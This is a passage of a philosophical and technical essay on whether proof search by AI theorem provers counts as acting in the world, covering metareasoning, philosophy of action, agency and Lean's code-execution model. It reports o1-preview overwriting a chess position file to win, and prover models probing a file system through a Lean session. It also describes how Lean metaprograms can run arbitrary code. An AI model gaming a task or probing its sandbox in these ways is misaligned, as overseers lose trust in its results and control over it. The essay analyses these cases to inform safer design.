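Decision theory offers a better-developed case for calling computation an action. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald ask how a machine with limited time should decide what to think about. They treat each computation as an action that the machine can choose, like any other, by its expected value. An ordinary action changes the world outside the machine. A computation changes only its internal state, while time passes. It is worth something because the machine may afterwards choose a better external action:

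net value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − value of the best action available now − cost of the time it takes

Suppose a prover has not yet found a proof. Outputting a proof is worth 100, and outputting nothing is worth 0. Another round of search has a 5% chance of finding a proof and reduces the payoff by 3. The expected value after the search, before subtracting the 3, is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the net value of searching is 5 − 0 − 3 = 2, and the prover should search. If the chance were 2%, the net value would be −1 and it should stop. If it already had a proof and a second one would add nothing, the net value of more search would be −3.

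The same reasoning applies to real budgets. Adamczewski found that success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved about 30 of every 100 conjectures with a limit of $50 each. If the trend held, a $500 limit would raise that to about 40. Trying the 70 unresolved conjectures for up to another $450 each could cost $31,500, or around $3,150 for each of the ten or so additional results. Those already resolved cost an average of $10. Someone who values a resolved conjecture at $1,000 should therefore stop well before the $500 limit.

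On this account, search is a series of choices with benefits and drawbacks. That counts against any version of the answers-only claim on which a prover chooses nothing until it answers. But it doesn't make search a form of acting in the world. Russell and Wefald define a computation's value in terms of the external actions it may improve, so their formula would have nothing to measure without a distinction between internal computations and external actions.

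They also assume that a computation affects the outside world only by taking time. This simplifies the theory, but a particular program may not satisfy it. Suppose the round of search with a net value of 2 also has a 1% chance of deleting work that its user values at 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so the true net value is −8. A prover whose formula included only proofs and time would still run the search.

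### Physical moves made in order to think

A step taken only to find something out can count as acting in the world, and David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's study of the video game Tetris is good evidence for this. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) examined how players handle the falling pieces, which they can turn and slide before they land. If players worked out the best position before moving a piece, they would make only the moves needed to put it there.

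Kirsh and Maglio built a version of Tetris that recorded the precise timing of every keystroke. They also tested players' perception with briefly displayed images, and wrote a program that played Tetris to compare its behavior with people's. The players made many moves that a plan for placing the piece couldn't explain. Some turned a piece before it was fully visible, which helped them identify it. Others slid a piece to the side wall and back, which made it easier to judge its column before dropping it from high up.

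*The Extended Mind* (Andy Clark and David Chalmers, 1998) reports that rotating a Tetris piece 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. A player who presses the button can therefore see the result in less than a third of the time it takes to imagine it.

Kirsh and Maglio call a Tetris move "pragmatic" if it brings the player physically closer to a goal, and "epistemic" if it uncovers information that is hidden or hard to work out mentally. Players making epistemic moves still pressed keys and changed the position of pieces in a running game. So a prover may be acting even when it runs a program only to learn something. For example, an agent that writes a script to look for counterexamples takes an epistemic action that also puts a file on a disk.

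The study gives weaker support to the argument that all search is acting. A Tetris piece on a screen is clearly outside the player's head, but a Lean proof state is outside the neural network and inside the prover as a whole. Running a tactic could therefore be like either turning the piece or imagining the turn. It looks more like imagining if the result exists only in the search program's memory and is deleted with the branch.

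### Chess moves and interference with the board

The original argument uses "action" in two senses. In a decision process, an action is whatever the policy selects and the transition function takes as input. The state it changes may be a robot's position or a list of formulas. Acting in the world, in the ordinary sense, requires more than this, although philosophers disagree about how much more. The premise that search consists of actions is true in the technical sense, but the conclusion that search is a form of acting in the world requires the ordinary sense.

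Chess illustrates the difference. A move changes the position according to the rules, and it is the same move whether the players push wooden pieces, write letters, or call out moves without a board. A player can also affect a game in ways that aren't moves. Sliding a rook to another square while the opponent is looking away changes where the pieces stand, but no rule of chess describes it.

In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave language-model agents access to a shell and asked them to beat a strong chess program. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview overwrote the file that stored the position so that it had a winning game. A reinforcement-learning model of the whole setup could list both a chess move and this edit as actions, because each is a change of state that a program selected, even though the edit is not a move in chess.

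For a prover, the corresponding distinction is between applying `induction` to a goal and altering the Lean installation so that it accepts a false proof. Most search steps fall short of chess moves, however. A chess player has to commit to a move before the opponent replies, whereas a prover, as Kripner and Straka point out, doesn't commit to its intermediate steps. Trying a tactic and dropping it is closer to a player's analysis before moving, which leaves the position on the board unchanged.

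The prover does more than consider a tactic, since Lean executes it. But a chess program also executes its analysis, by making and unmaking moves on a board in its memory. This is harmless because unmaking a move restores everything the move changed. The same is true of a tactic only if its effects stay within the proof state. We can't tell from the reinforcement-learning model whether they do, because its transition function includes only the changes that the researchers chose to represent. For example, the model would be the same whether or not a tactic also wrote a file.

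### When the moves are arbitrary code

What a model of this kind leaves out depends on what the prover may do at each step. The prover in *Nazrin* (2026) chooses from a finite set of small "atomic" tactics, so its developers could read the code for each one and check what it changes. Most trained provers instead generate tactics as free text. Wang and colleagues limit how long each tactic may run and filter out some unsuitable commands before Lean runs them, including `sorry`, which closes a goal without proving it. These measures protect the search, but there are still far too many possible tactics for anyone to inspect in advance.

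An agent in a shell can run any command, so its steps can change much more than the proof state, and going back to an earlier proof state no longer undoes everything. The search of Wang and colleagues uses Lean's own operations to save a proof state and restore it later. Restoring the goal `⊢ 0 + n = n` in this way would not bring back a file that a shell agent had deleted in the meantime or recall a message that it had sent.

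An agent with a shell uses it to compile its proof, and could use the same shell to modify Mathlib, the Lean toolchain or the file that states the theorem. Adamczewski gives this risk as the reason for checking each proof in separate containers, which receive only the agent's Lean source. A list of tactics could describe what AlphaProof did during a search, but it would omit most of the important actions of an agent with a shell.

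Provers sometimes use this freedom even when nobody has given them a shell. *h1* (2026) reports some attempts by its models to explore the computer's file system through an interactive Lean session meant for testing proofs. The developers then told the models that the session was isolated, to discourage such attempts and avoid wasting the budget. In the reinforcement-learning formalism, a command that lists a directory and a command that tests a lemma are both text sent to Lean. But the first has nothing to do with any open goal, and what it could find or change depends on how the developers set up the machine.

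## Whether reasoning is something one does

In reinforcement learning, anything that a policy selects is an action. Philosophers of action use a stricter test, because they want to separate what people do, such as raising an arm, from what merely happens to them, such as an arm jerking in their sleep. If searching for a proof is something one does in this sense, a prover that reasons is already acting before it gives an answer. That would threaten the answers-only claim, provided that this kind of action is also an action in the world.

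### One action, many descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense, "Why?" is a request for the person's reason, as opposed to evidence or a mere cause, and it doesn't apply if the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". Her main example is a man at a pump. He moves his arm up and down, which pumps poisoned water, which refills the supply of a house, which poisons the people inside. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping, and if they ask why he is pumping, he can say that he is refilling the supply. Each answer describes the same action more fully. But if he knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, he pumps intentionally but doesn't intentionally poison anyone.

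Donald Davidson used the same idea to say which events are actions. In "Agency", a 1971 essay included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he proposes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if they did it intentionally under some description. A man who spills his coffee and means to spill it does so intentionally. If he thinks it is tea and means to spill the tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, because he meant to empty the cup. If the coffee spills because someone jogs his arm, the spill isn't his action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers accept some tie of this kind between action and intention.

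The test also covers mistakes. Nobody can intentionally miscalculate a sum, but a miscalculation is a calculation, and the person did intend to calculate. By the same reasoning, a failed attempt at a proof is as much an action as a successful one.

An action can have results far from the person's body. In another of Davidson's examples, a queen moves her hand, which empties a vial of poison into the king's ear, which kills him. Davidson argues that moving her hand and killing the king are one action, because once she has moved her hand there is nothing left for her to do. He writes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." We can stretch the description of an action to include more of its results, which Davidson, following Joel Feinberg, calls the accordion effect.

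Suppose a language-model agent is trying to prove a lemma. It submits one line of code that tests the lemma on small numbers and saves the results under a file name its user had already given to some notes. Once the machine runs the line, we can say that the agent produced some text, ran a program, tested the lemma and overwrote the notes. If it intentionally tested the lemma, then by Davidson's test it also overwrote the notes, though not intentionally, like his naval officer who aims at one battleship and sinks another. The fact that the agent only produced text doesn't change this, since Davidson's queen only moved her hand when she killed the king.

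If the agent intended nothing, overwriting the notes wasn't its action. It may still have been the user's, since the user started the program. When a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter, not the bat, broke the window. We can use Davidson's test to decide whose action this was, if it was anyone's, but we don't need it to know that the notes are gone.

A language-model agent can usually print a reason if someone asks why it ran a line, but that may not show that it intended to run it. Anscombe questions whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. Her test for intention also requires people to know what they are doing without observing themselves, as Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. The agent's printed reason might be only a plausible guess about why the line appeared.

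People don't always meet this standard either. Speaks points out that self-deceived people act intentionally while wrong about their reasons. Davidson describes a man who intentionally makes ten carbon copies as he writes, without knowing whether he is succeeding. So if an agent printed a false reason, that alone wouldn't show that it intended nothing.

### When an idea arrives

Davidson can say that all basic actions are bodily movements only by stretching "movement" to include mental acts like deciding and computing. He calls these mental acts difficult examples and sets them aside, and proof search is one of them.

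Suppose someone sets out to prove in their head that the sum of two odd numbers is even. They think about what "odd" means, and it occurs to them to treat the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. The sum is then 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Was having that idea something they did, or did it just happen to them?

In *Mental Action*, Antonia Peacocke distinguishes mental action from mere mental activity. When the visual system combines several features into one object, part of the mind is active, but the person doesn't control the process and may know nothing about it. Adding 67 and 78, by contrast, can be something the whole person does, guided by an idea of what they are trying to achieve. Philosophers now mostly accept that there are mental actions, but disagree about how much of thinking is action.

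Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, thinks they include very little. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, reconstructs his main argument, which comes down to three premises:

1. Once people have set their minds to a problem, the process that produces an answer runs largely without their will.
2. They therefore don't intentionally control which answer arrives.
3. If people don't intentionally control an event, it isn't an action of theirs.

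So the arrival of a judgment, a decision or an idea is not an action. The only actions are preparatory, such as turning to the problem, concentrating on it or clearing one's mind. In the example, thinking about the theorem is an action, but hitting on 2a + 1 is not. Strawson also appeals to how thinking feels to him. After the preparation, he writes, "the rest is waiting, seeing if anything happens".

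The first premise fits the common experience of being stuck on a problem and then suddenly seeing the answer. The third is much weaker. Seli argues that it requires direct control, meaning control that isn't exercised by doing something else first, and that people lack this even over the preparation that Strawson counts as action. The premise would also rule out some ordinary bodily actions. A marksman can't steer a bullet after firing, yet hitting the bull's-eye is one of Davidson's examples of an action. Strawson could reply that solving a problem is an action only in the way that hitting a target is, since the thinker does something and the rest is up to nature. But then his disagreement with Davidson is smaller than it appears.

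Seli also doubts that Strawson's experience is independent evidence, because beliefs about agency may affect how much agency people feel. He cites an experiment in which some participants read essays against free will before performing a simple action that had an effect. People normally perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. This shift was smaller in those who had read the essays, which suggests a weaker sense of control. Seli acknowledges that the experiment involved physical actions, so it supports his explanation of Strawson's experience only indirectly.

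The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that, strictly speaking, people can't try to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g", but they can try to bring it about that they think of seven. They may succeed by keeping their attention on the task and silently counting the names that come up. Those are mental actions, even if "goat" coming to mind isn't. Nobody could set out to think of "goat" in particular, since the intention would already contain the thought. Likewise, the person looking for a proof can't set out to think of 2a + 1.

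But an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Antonia Peacocke imagines someone who needs an adjective for a word game. The player rejects the few nouns that come to mind first and keeps going until "squishy" turns up. The player never intended to think of "squishy", but did intend to think of an adjective, and reached one by controlling the search. Hitting on 2a + 1 could likewise be intentional under the description "finding a usable form for an odd number", particularly if the person had already tried and rejected other forms. This seems the best answer to Strawson, because it accepts that nobody chooses which idea will come to mind.

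The philosopher Christopher Peacocke counts far more of thinking as action than Strawson does, including judging, calculating and reasoning. In *Mental Action and Self-Awareness* (2009), he compares awareness of mental actions with awareness of bodily ones. People can know that they are raising an arm without seeing or feeling it move, and they know in a similar way that they are working out a sum. This is almost the opposite of what Strawson reports from his own case, so introspection seems unlikely to settle the dispute. Carruthers goes further in *Mental actions*, a 2025 discussion of his book on explaining action, and argues that even mind-wandering is active.

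### Drawing a conclusion

Having the idea is only part of proving the theorem. The person also has to move from "the sum is 2(a + b + 1)" to "the sum is even", and that step seems less like waiting for something to arrive. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers an even easier step, in which someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses their shoes accordingly. He calls this a voluntary mental action, although it is quick and takes little effort.

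Boghossian's account relies on what he calls the taking condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) defends the condition with the example of a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The content of the first thought helps to produce the second, but he isn't inferring one from the other. The condition is also meant to explain why people are responsible for their reasoning. We blame them for reasoning badly, but not for digesting badly, because they control how they reason.

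The main objection is a regress that goes back to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Suppose the person believes P, that the sum is twice a whole number, and R, that twice any whole number is even. They are about to conclude C, that the sum is even. By the taking condition, they must take P and R to support C. If this taking is just another belief, "if P and R, then C", they still have to infer C, now from three beliefs. That inference requires another taking, and so on, so they never reach C. A similar problem arises if they inferred that P and R support C, because that inference needed a taking of its own.

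Boghossian used to think these regresses were unanswerable, but now believes he can answer both. He thinks people find it obvious that simple premises support a conclusion, just as they find some logical truths obvious, so they don't have to infer it. He also thinks a general state of mind can guide behavior without further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and a forehand if it comes to the right, doesn't have to work out which stroke to play.

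The tennis example shows that the regress isn't inevitable. But if people can go from a general intention to a stroke without inference, perhaps they can also go from premises to a conclusion without first taking anything to support anything. Wright (2012) recommends dropping the taking condition, and *Inference Without the Taking Condition* develops a view of inference that doesn't need it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, describe the core of inference as a transition between thoughts that follows a rule built into the thinker's mind.

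If Lean's kernel has a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, it accepts the second applied to the first as a proof of Q. This rule is built into the kernel's code, so the proof doesn't need an extra premise permitting it. If it did, that premise would need another, and no proof would ever be complete. This supports Boghossian's critics insofar as it shows that some steps must follow rules the reasoner doesn't consult. A person who carefully works through a proof may still take one line to support the next.

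### In the head, on paper and by enumeration

These views give different answers about a program that generates every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and sends each to a checker until one passes. The program does no thinking in any familiar sense. With enough time and memory it will find a proof of any theorem that has one, though with 50 symbols there are already about 98 million billion strings of length ten. Most of the views were developed for people, so the last column extends them to a new case.

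| View | A person searching in their head | A program that enumerates proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | An action, since the person means to find a proof | An action only if the program intends something |
| Strawson | Turning to the problem is an action, but the arrival of ideas isn't | No action, since there is no mind to set to the problem |
| Mele | Trying to bring an idea about is an action, but its arrival need not be | No action, since the program isn't trying to bring about a thought |
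| Christopher Peacocke | Judging and calculating are actions too | No action unless the program judges or calculates as people do |
| Boghossian | Drawing the conclusion is an action | No inference, since we don't hold machines responsible |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | An inference, if built-in rules guide the steps | No inference in generating strings, though the checker follows built-in rules |

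The enumerating program does not infer when it generates a candidate, because it never goes from a premise to a conclusion. Vampire does, so it comes closer to inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, provided that its formulas count as thoughts. Boghossian would exclude Vampire too, and says that at best we hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its reasoning. But he says his notion of inference is the one that matters for judging whether people are rational. He allows that a simpler notion, on which one state leads to another because of its content, may fit what people call inference in machines. His argument therefore leaves open whether provers reason in that simpler sense.

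Everyone agrees that a person reasoning with pencil and paper performs bodily actions. The open question is whether the writing is part of the reasoning or only helps it along. Jenkins, in *Reasoning's relation to bodily action*, considers people who reason out loud. On the usual view, they judge silently and then express the judgment, but Jenkins asks why they would then speak. They needn't be trying to inform anyone or to help themselves remember, and they aren't talking for no reason. Often they are speaking just to work something out, so Jenkins concludes that saying the words can be the judgment itself. The same goes for planning a route by drawing on a map.

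One can object that the person could have reached the same judgment in silence. Jenkins replies that this confuses a type of act with a particular instance of it. Someone who signals by winking could have signaled another way, but the wink is still the signal.

If Jenkins is right, writing down (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) can be both a step in a proof and a change to a sheet of paper. Someone who works through the same steps in their head, for the same reasons, changes no paper. So whether reasoning alters its surroundings depends on the medium in which someone carries it out. Even if the paper is then part of the person's mind, as one could argue in the spirit of Clark and Chalmers, other people can still read it or tear it up.

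### Agents that can do very little

Philosophers who write about AI usually ask whether a system is an agent rather than whether each of its steps is an action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that agents learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Systems trained on correct examples and systems trained by reinforcement both do this. Butlin counts only the second group as agents, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what it makes possible later. In proof search, for instance, the `induction` tactic is worth choosing only because a prover may be able to close the goals it leaves.

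By this test, a prover that learned from rewards for finished proofs would be an agent, and one that learned only to copy human proofs wouldn't be, even if both applied `induction` at the same point. The enumerating program would also fail, because it learns nothing.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes the stronger claim that we can reasonably say systems act for reasons when they use a model of their environment to search ahead. AlphaProof looks like a candidate. But trying a tactic is closer to a chess player's analysis than to a move, so the action AlphaProof takes for a reason might be outputting the finished proof, with the search as the deliberation before it.

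Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this standard for acting for reasons is too weak. The human brain also calculates the likely results of movements, in ways people can't notice or reflect on, and we wouldn't call behavior intentional just because such calculations produced it. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether there are other ways to do so. The enumerating program clearly doesn't meet this condition. A language-model agent that rejects its own plan might, but only if the text of its reflection is connected in the right way to what it does next.

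Dung prefers to describe agency along five dimensions instead of drawing a single line:

- **goal-directedness**, which means seeking out certain states in many situations
- **autonomy**, which means starting its own behavior and learning from the world
- **efficacy**, which means affecting the world without someone else's help
- **planning**, which means making choices that depend on each other over time
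- **intentionality**, which means acting for reasons

A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. A pocket calculator, Bostrom's example of an existing oracle, is not, because assuming that it wants to get sums right doesn't help us predict what it will do. A chess program is, because its moves are easier to predict if we assume that it is trying to win material.

Of Dung's five dimensions of agency, efficacy matters most for the answers-only claim. Dung says that a language model that only outputs text lacks efficacy, because a person has to act on the text before anything happens. A program that plays a video game has a little, since it changes a virtual world. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can move only their eyes. Dung ranks them low on efficacy and high on the other four dimensions, and still regards them as agents. On his account, a prover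 could therefore have goals, make long plans and even reason about its reasons while doing almost nothing to its surroundings. If its developers gave it access to a shell, its efficacy would rise without any change in how it reasons.

Newer work also leaves room for a prover to be an agent without being able to change anything beyond its own search. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, and explicitly includes artificial systems. AlphaProof's estimates of which tactics bring a proof closer might count as such modeling, although they concern only proof states. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, criticize most definitions of AI agency for relying on autonomy and goal-directedness, and look for a minimal notion that people can check by inspecting a system. A prover might meet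 that standard too.

### Actions that stay inside the reasoner

Even if Strawson is wrong, and drawing a conclusion is an action that machines can perform, the answers-only claim could still be true, because not every action changes something outside the agent. Someone who proves in their head that the sum of two odd numbers is even changes their own beliefs. Their brain also uses some energy, but supporters of the claim already set such by-products aside. A prover that kept all its reasoning in its own memory could be acting in the same way, like the machines in Russell and Wefald's theory, and its proof could still be the only thing that anyone else received.

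The answers-only claim also can't be defended on the grounds that a prover has no intentions and so never really acts, because a program without intentions can still affect the world. Suppose the checker runs any code it finds in a candidate proof. The enumerating program, working through its strings in order, would eventually generate one containing a command to delete a file. Running that command would delete the file, even though the program had no goal, drew no inference and intended nothing.

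## Pure computation, side effects and what Lean code can do

The command in the last example would delete a file only if something ran it. A checker that only compared the string with the rules for a valid proof would reject it without deleting the file. To work out which of these a real system does, we need to distinguish a program's result, its side effects and its physical by-products. The result is the value the program returns, such as a proof or a verdict. A side effect is a change the program makes beyond returning that result, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. Physical by-products are the effects that running any computation has on its surroundings, such as giving off heat, using power and taking time.

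When Lean compiles the proof of 0 + n = n, the result is a proof term that the kernel has accepted. Lean also saves a compiled file to disk, which is a side effect, and the processor warms slightly. A side effect need not be accidental, since the user probably wanted the compiled file. Supporters of the answers-only claim set aside physical by-products such as heat, so their fourth premise amounts to saying that proof search has no side effects.

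### Heat, power and time

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Sutherland posted unpacks to about 61.6 gigabytes, or 493 billion bits. Landauer's limit for erasing all of it is 1.4 billionths of a joule, far less than real computers use. A 10-watt bulb uses that minimum amount in less than a billionth of a second.

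Charles Bennett later showed that a computer could in principle avoid even this energy loss if every step were reversible, because it would never have to erase anything. But it would still have to change its physical state to compute, so it wouldn't be physically inert either.

By-products such as heat are, alone, a poor test of whether a program acts in the world. Every program has them, even the one in a pocket calculator, so the test would count all computing as acting. Measuring their size doesn't help much either. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a Lean project that had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. Its build took over 240,000 CPU hours on a supercomputer, or about 27 years on a single processor, to confirm something that, according to the post, was never in doubt. Judged by heat, that build would be a much greater act than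 a command that deletes someone's only copy of a thesis in a fraction of a second.

### Functions that only return a value

Some programming languages explicitly separate results from side effects. School of Haskell's *Pure Functions, Laziness, I/O, and Monads* defines a pure function as one that returns the same result whenever it gets the same arguments, and has no access to anything outside them. A proof checker can be pure in this sense, since the same statement and proof should always get the same verdict. A language model whose output is partly random isn't pure unless we count the random numbers among its inputs.

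A purely functional program has no side effects, yet people run programs to change a file, put something on a screen or send a message. Peyton Jones (2001) explains this puzzle for Haskell in *Tackling the Awkward Squad*. Borning, in *I/O in Purely Functional Languages*, compares it to Descartes' problem of how an incorporeal mind can interact with a body.

One solution is to put the side effects in a separate program, a "wrapper". The pure program takes in text and returns text, while the wrapper reads the input from one file and writes the output to another. The first version of Haskell extended this idea. A program returned a list of requests, such as "read this file" or "write this text to that file", and the wrapper carried out each request and passed back a response.

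A language-model agent works in much the same way. The model receives text and returns text, which may contain a command. A surrounding program, the wrapper, runs the command and adds its output to the model's next input. People who install an agent get both parts, so their files change even though it is fair to say that the model by itself only answers and the wrapper does the acting. What the pair can do depends heavily on which requests the wrapper accepts. Peyton Jones criticizes Haskell's early design because ordinary users could hardly add new kinds of request. For safety, that restriction is an advantage, and a wrapper that passes every command to a shell lacks it.

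Haskell later replaced the list of requests with a special type for input and output. Peyton Jones introduces it with a simplified definition:

```haskell
type IO a = World -> (a, World)
```

In this picture, which he considers helpful but not entirely satisfactory, a value of type `IO a` takes in the state of the whole world and returns a result of type `a` together with a changed world. Haskell programmers call such a value an "action". It has an effect only when the program performs it. For example, a program can put two printing actions in a list and compute that the list has length 2 without printing anything.

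In reinforcement learning, an "action" is whatever a policy selects, whereas a Haskell action would typically have an effect if someone performed it, even if nobody ever does. Haskell's sense is closer to the question of acting in the world, because the type `IO` marks code that, in the words of *Chapter 7* of a Haskell textbook, "could cause things to occur in the world".

### When the code in a Lean file runs

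Lean is a functional programming language as well as a proof assistant, and it uses the same `IO` type. A short file shows the difference between checking an action and performing it:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := 2 * n

def announce (n : Nat) : IO Unit :=
  IO.println s!"Twice {n} is {double n}"

theorem same : announce 21 = announce 21 := rfl

#eval announce 21
```

The function `double` is pure. The function `announce` takes a number and returns an action that prints a sentence. The theorem states that `announce 21` equals itself, which the kernel confirms without printing anything. The last line makes Lean perform the action while processing the file, so the message "Twice 21 is 42" appears without anyone compiling the file into a program and running it.

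The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages of this processing. The table shows when code from the file, or from the libraries it imports, can run.

| Stage | What Lean does | Code from the file or its imports | Access to input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Loads the imported libraries | Their initialization code runs | Yes |
| Parsing | Turns text into syntax trees | Their rules for new notation apply | Not normally |
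| Macro expansion | Rewrites shorthand into more basic syntax | Their macros run | Not normally |
| Elaboration | Builds complete terms | Tactics, metaprograms and `#eval` commands run | Yes |
| Kernel check | Checks the terms | None runs | No |

Lean processes a file one command at a time. It reads a command, elaborates it, has the kernel check any new definitions or theorems, and then moves on to the next. A command can therefore define notation that changes how Lean reads the rest of the file. Initialization comes first, so importing a library can run some of its code before Lean elaborates any of the user's code.

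Lean's designers had good reasons to allow this. Ullrich (2023) points out in *An Extensible Theorem Proving Frontend* that mathematical notation grows every year and can be specific to a field, an author or even a single paper. Users therefore need to add notation, and rules for interpreting it, as they go. They also want to write their own tactics. In Lean they do all of this in the general-purpose language that its developers used to write most of Lean itself.

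The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that tactics and other meta-code "can perform arbitrary actions when run". They can read, change and delete files, start other programs, and send or receive data over a network. The operating system limits them to the permissions of the account that started Lean. On a laptop, these normally cover all the user's own documents but not files reserved for an administrator. On a server, they may cover very little if the administrator has set up a separate account for compiling proofs. In both cases, a tactic from a stranger's library has the same permissions as one the user wrote.

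Just viewing a proof in a code editor can run it, because an editor with Lean support starts Lean to display the goals. Carneiro (2022) explained to a user that this is why VS Code asks whether they trust a folder and doesn't let Lean run there until they agree.

### What the kernel computes

The kernel also does a lot of computing, but much narrower computing. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, its core operations are working out the type of a term, reducing terms to simpler ones, and deciding whether two terms are equal by definition. None of these operations reads a file or sends a message, and no term can make the kernel do so. A term like `announce 21` describes a printing action, but the kernel cannot perform it.

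A Lean user can choose where a calculation runs. The tactic `decide` proves a statement like 2 + 2 ≠ 5 by running a procedure that works out whether it is true. By default, the elaborator evaluates this procedure, and then the kernel evaluates it again. With the option `+kernel`, only the kernel evaluates it. With `+native`, Lean compiles the procedure into machine code, runs that, and adds the answer as an axiom. This can be much faster, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a checker's verdict to be believed.

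The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies on Lean's kernel for some calculations. Sutherland reports that five of the proof's modules exceeded the default step limit of lean4lean, an independent checker, during `decide +kernel` computations. All five passed when he raised the limit. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so none of them relies on a result from `+native`.

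As those five modules show, a proof can take a lot of computation to check. Someone can even construct terms on which Lean's kernel never finishes, though according to the Lean Language Reference this happens only on purpose. A proof that takes the kernel a week to check uses electricity and delays whoever is waiting for the result, but these are physical by-products. Like Haskell's pure programs, the kernel still needs a wrapper, which reads the proof and reports the result.

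### Proofs as data and proofs as programs

Metamath, which Norman Megill began developing in the 1990s, doesn't let its users run code in this way. A Metamath proof is a list of labels, each naming a hypothesis, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The verifier goes through the list and keeps a stack of formulas. For a hypothesis, it adds the formula to the stack. For an axiom or theorem, it removes the formulas that the axiom or theorem requires, checks that they fit the required pattern, and adds the conclusion. It accepts the proof if the only formula left at the end is the one to be proved. A Metamath file can include another Metamath file by name, but the language has no instruction for changing a file or starting a program. The rules are simple enough that some verifiers are only a few hundred lines long.

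An exported Lean proof is also just data. The export lists names, expressions and declarations in the kernel's language, but not the tactics that produced them. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls the export "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem", because people can check it with software that contains none of Lean's code.

Files for several other proof assistants are more like Lean's source files than its exports, because processing them can run general-purpose code. Isabelle's theory files can contain blocks of ML, a general-purpose programming language, which Isabelle runs as it processes the file. Proofs written in Rocq's usual tactic language have little contact with the operating system, but a file can load OCaml plugins, which can do whatever other OCaml programs can. ACL2, a prover that engineers use to verify hardware and software, runs inside the programming language Lisp. Users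 must declare a "trust tag" before they can run operating-system commands or bypass ACL2's usual restrictions, and ACL2 reports the tag so that others know about it.

| Form of the proof | What happens when someone checks it | General code from the proof can run |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath file | A verifier follows a list of labels | No |
| Exported Lean proof | A kernel checks terms | No |
| Lean source | Lean elaborates the file and the kernel checks the terms | Yes, in any file |
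| Rocq source | Rocq runs tactics and loads any plugins | Yes, through plugins |
| Isabelle source | Isabelle runs proof commands and any ML code | Yes |
| ACL2 source | ACL2 evaluates Lisp and proves theorems | Yes, with a trust tag for the riskiest features |

This table lists the Riemann hypothesis proof twice, as Lean source and as an export. The source can run code on the computer of anyone who compiles it, but the export can't, which is why the Lean and Mathlib communities used the export for their final checks. Sutherland's instructions for checking the export don't require anyone to build the proof, and one checker, con-leche, checked all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Both forms prove the same theorem by the same argument, so the ability to change files or contact other computers comes from the language in which people or machines write proofs, not from proof itself.

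This separation is harder in some systems than in others. In *Arbitrary Metaprograms*, MohanadAhmed (2023) asked on Lean's forum how far metaprograms could interfere with accepted theorems. Wojciech Nawrocki replied by contrasting Lean with systems in the LCF tradition, where "theorem" is a protected data type and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. These systems don't have to record a proof, since the theorem's existence shows that the right functions ran. Isabelle belongs to this tradition, although it can record proof terms on request. Without a recorded proof, the only way to check the theorem again is to rerun the script, along with any side effects it has.

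Lean couldn't rely on this method. In the same discussion, Carneiro explained that metaprograms can directly modify Lean's store of definitions and theorems because its type system isn't strict enough to prevent it. Lean therefore depends on recorded proof terms that another program can check. The table of stages includes "not normally" for the same reason, since Lean's types are a good guide to what an honest programmer's code will do but can't restrict what a hostile programmer's code does.

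Even a file that contains only data can cause side effects if the program that reads it does not treat the contents as data throughout. Lean's compiled files store terms exactly as they appear in the computer's memory, so that Lean can load them quickly. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, one rechecking tool reads these files without validating their format, and an attacker could exploit this with a malformed file.

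### The lockdown-mode debate

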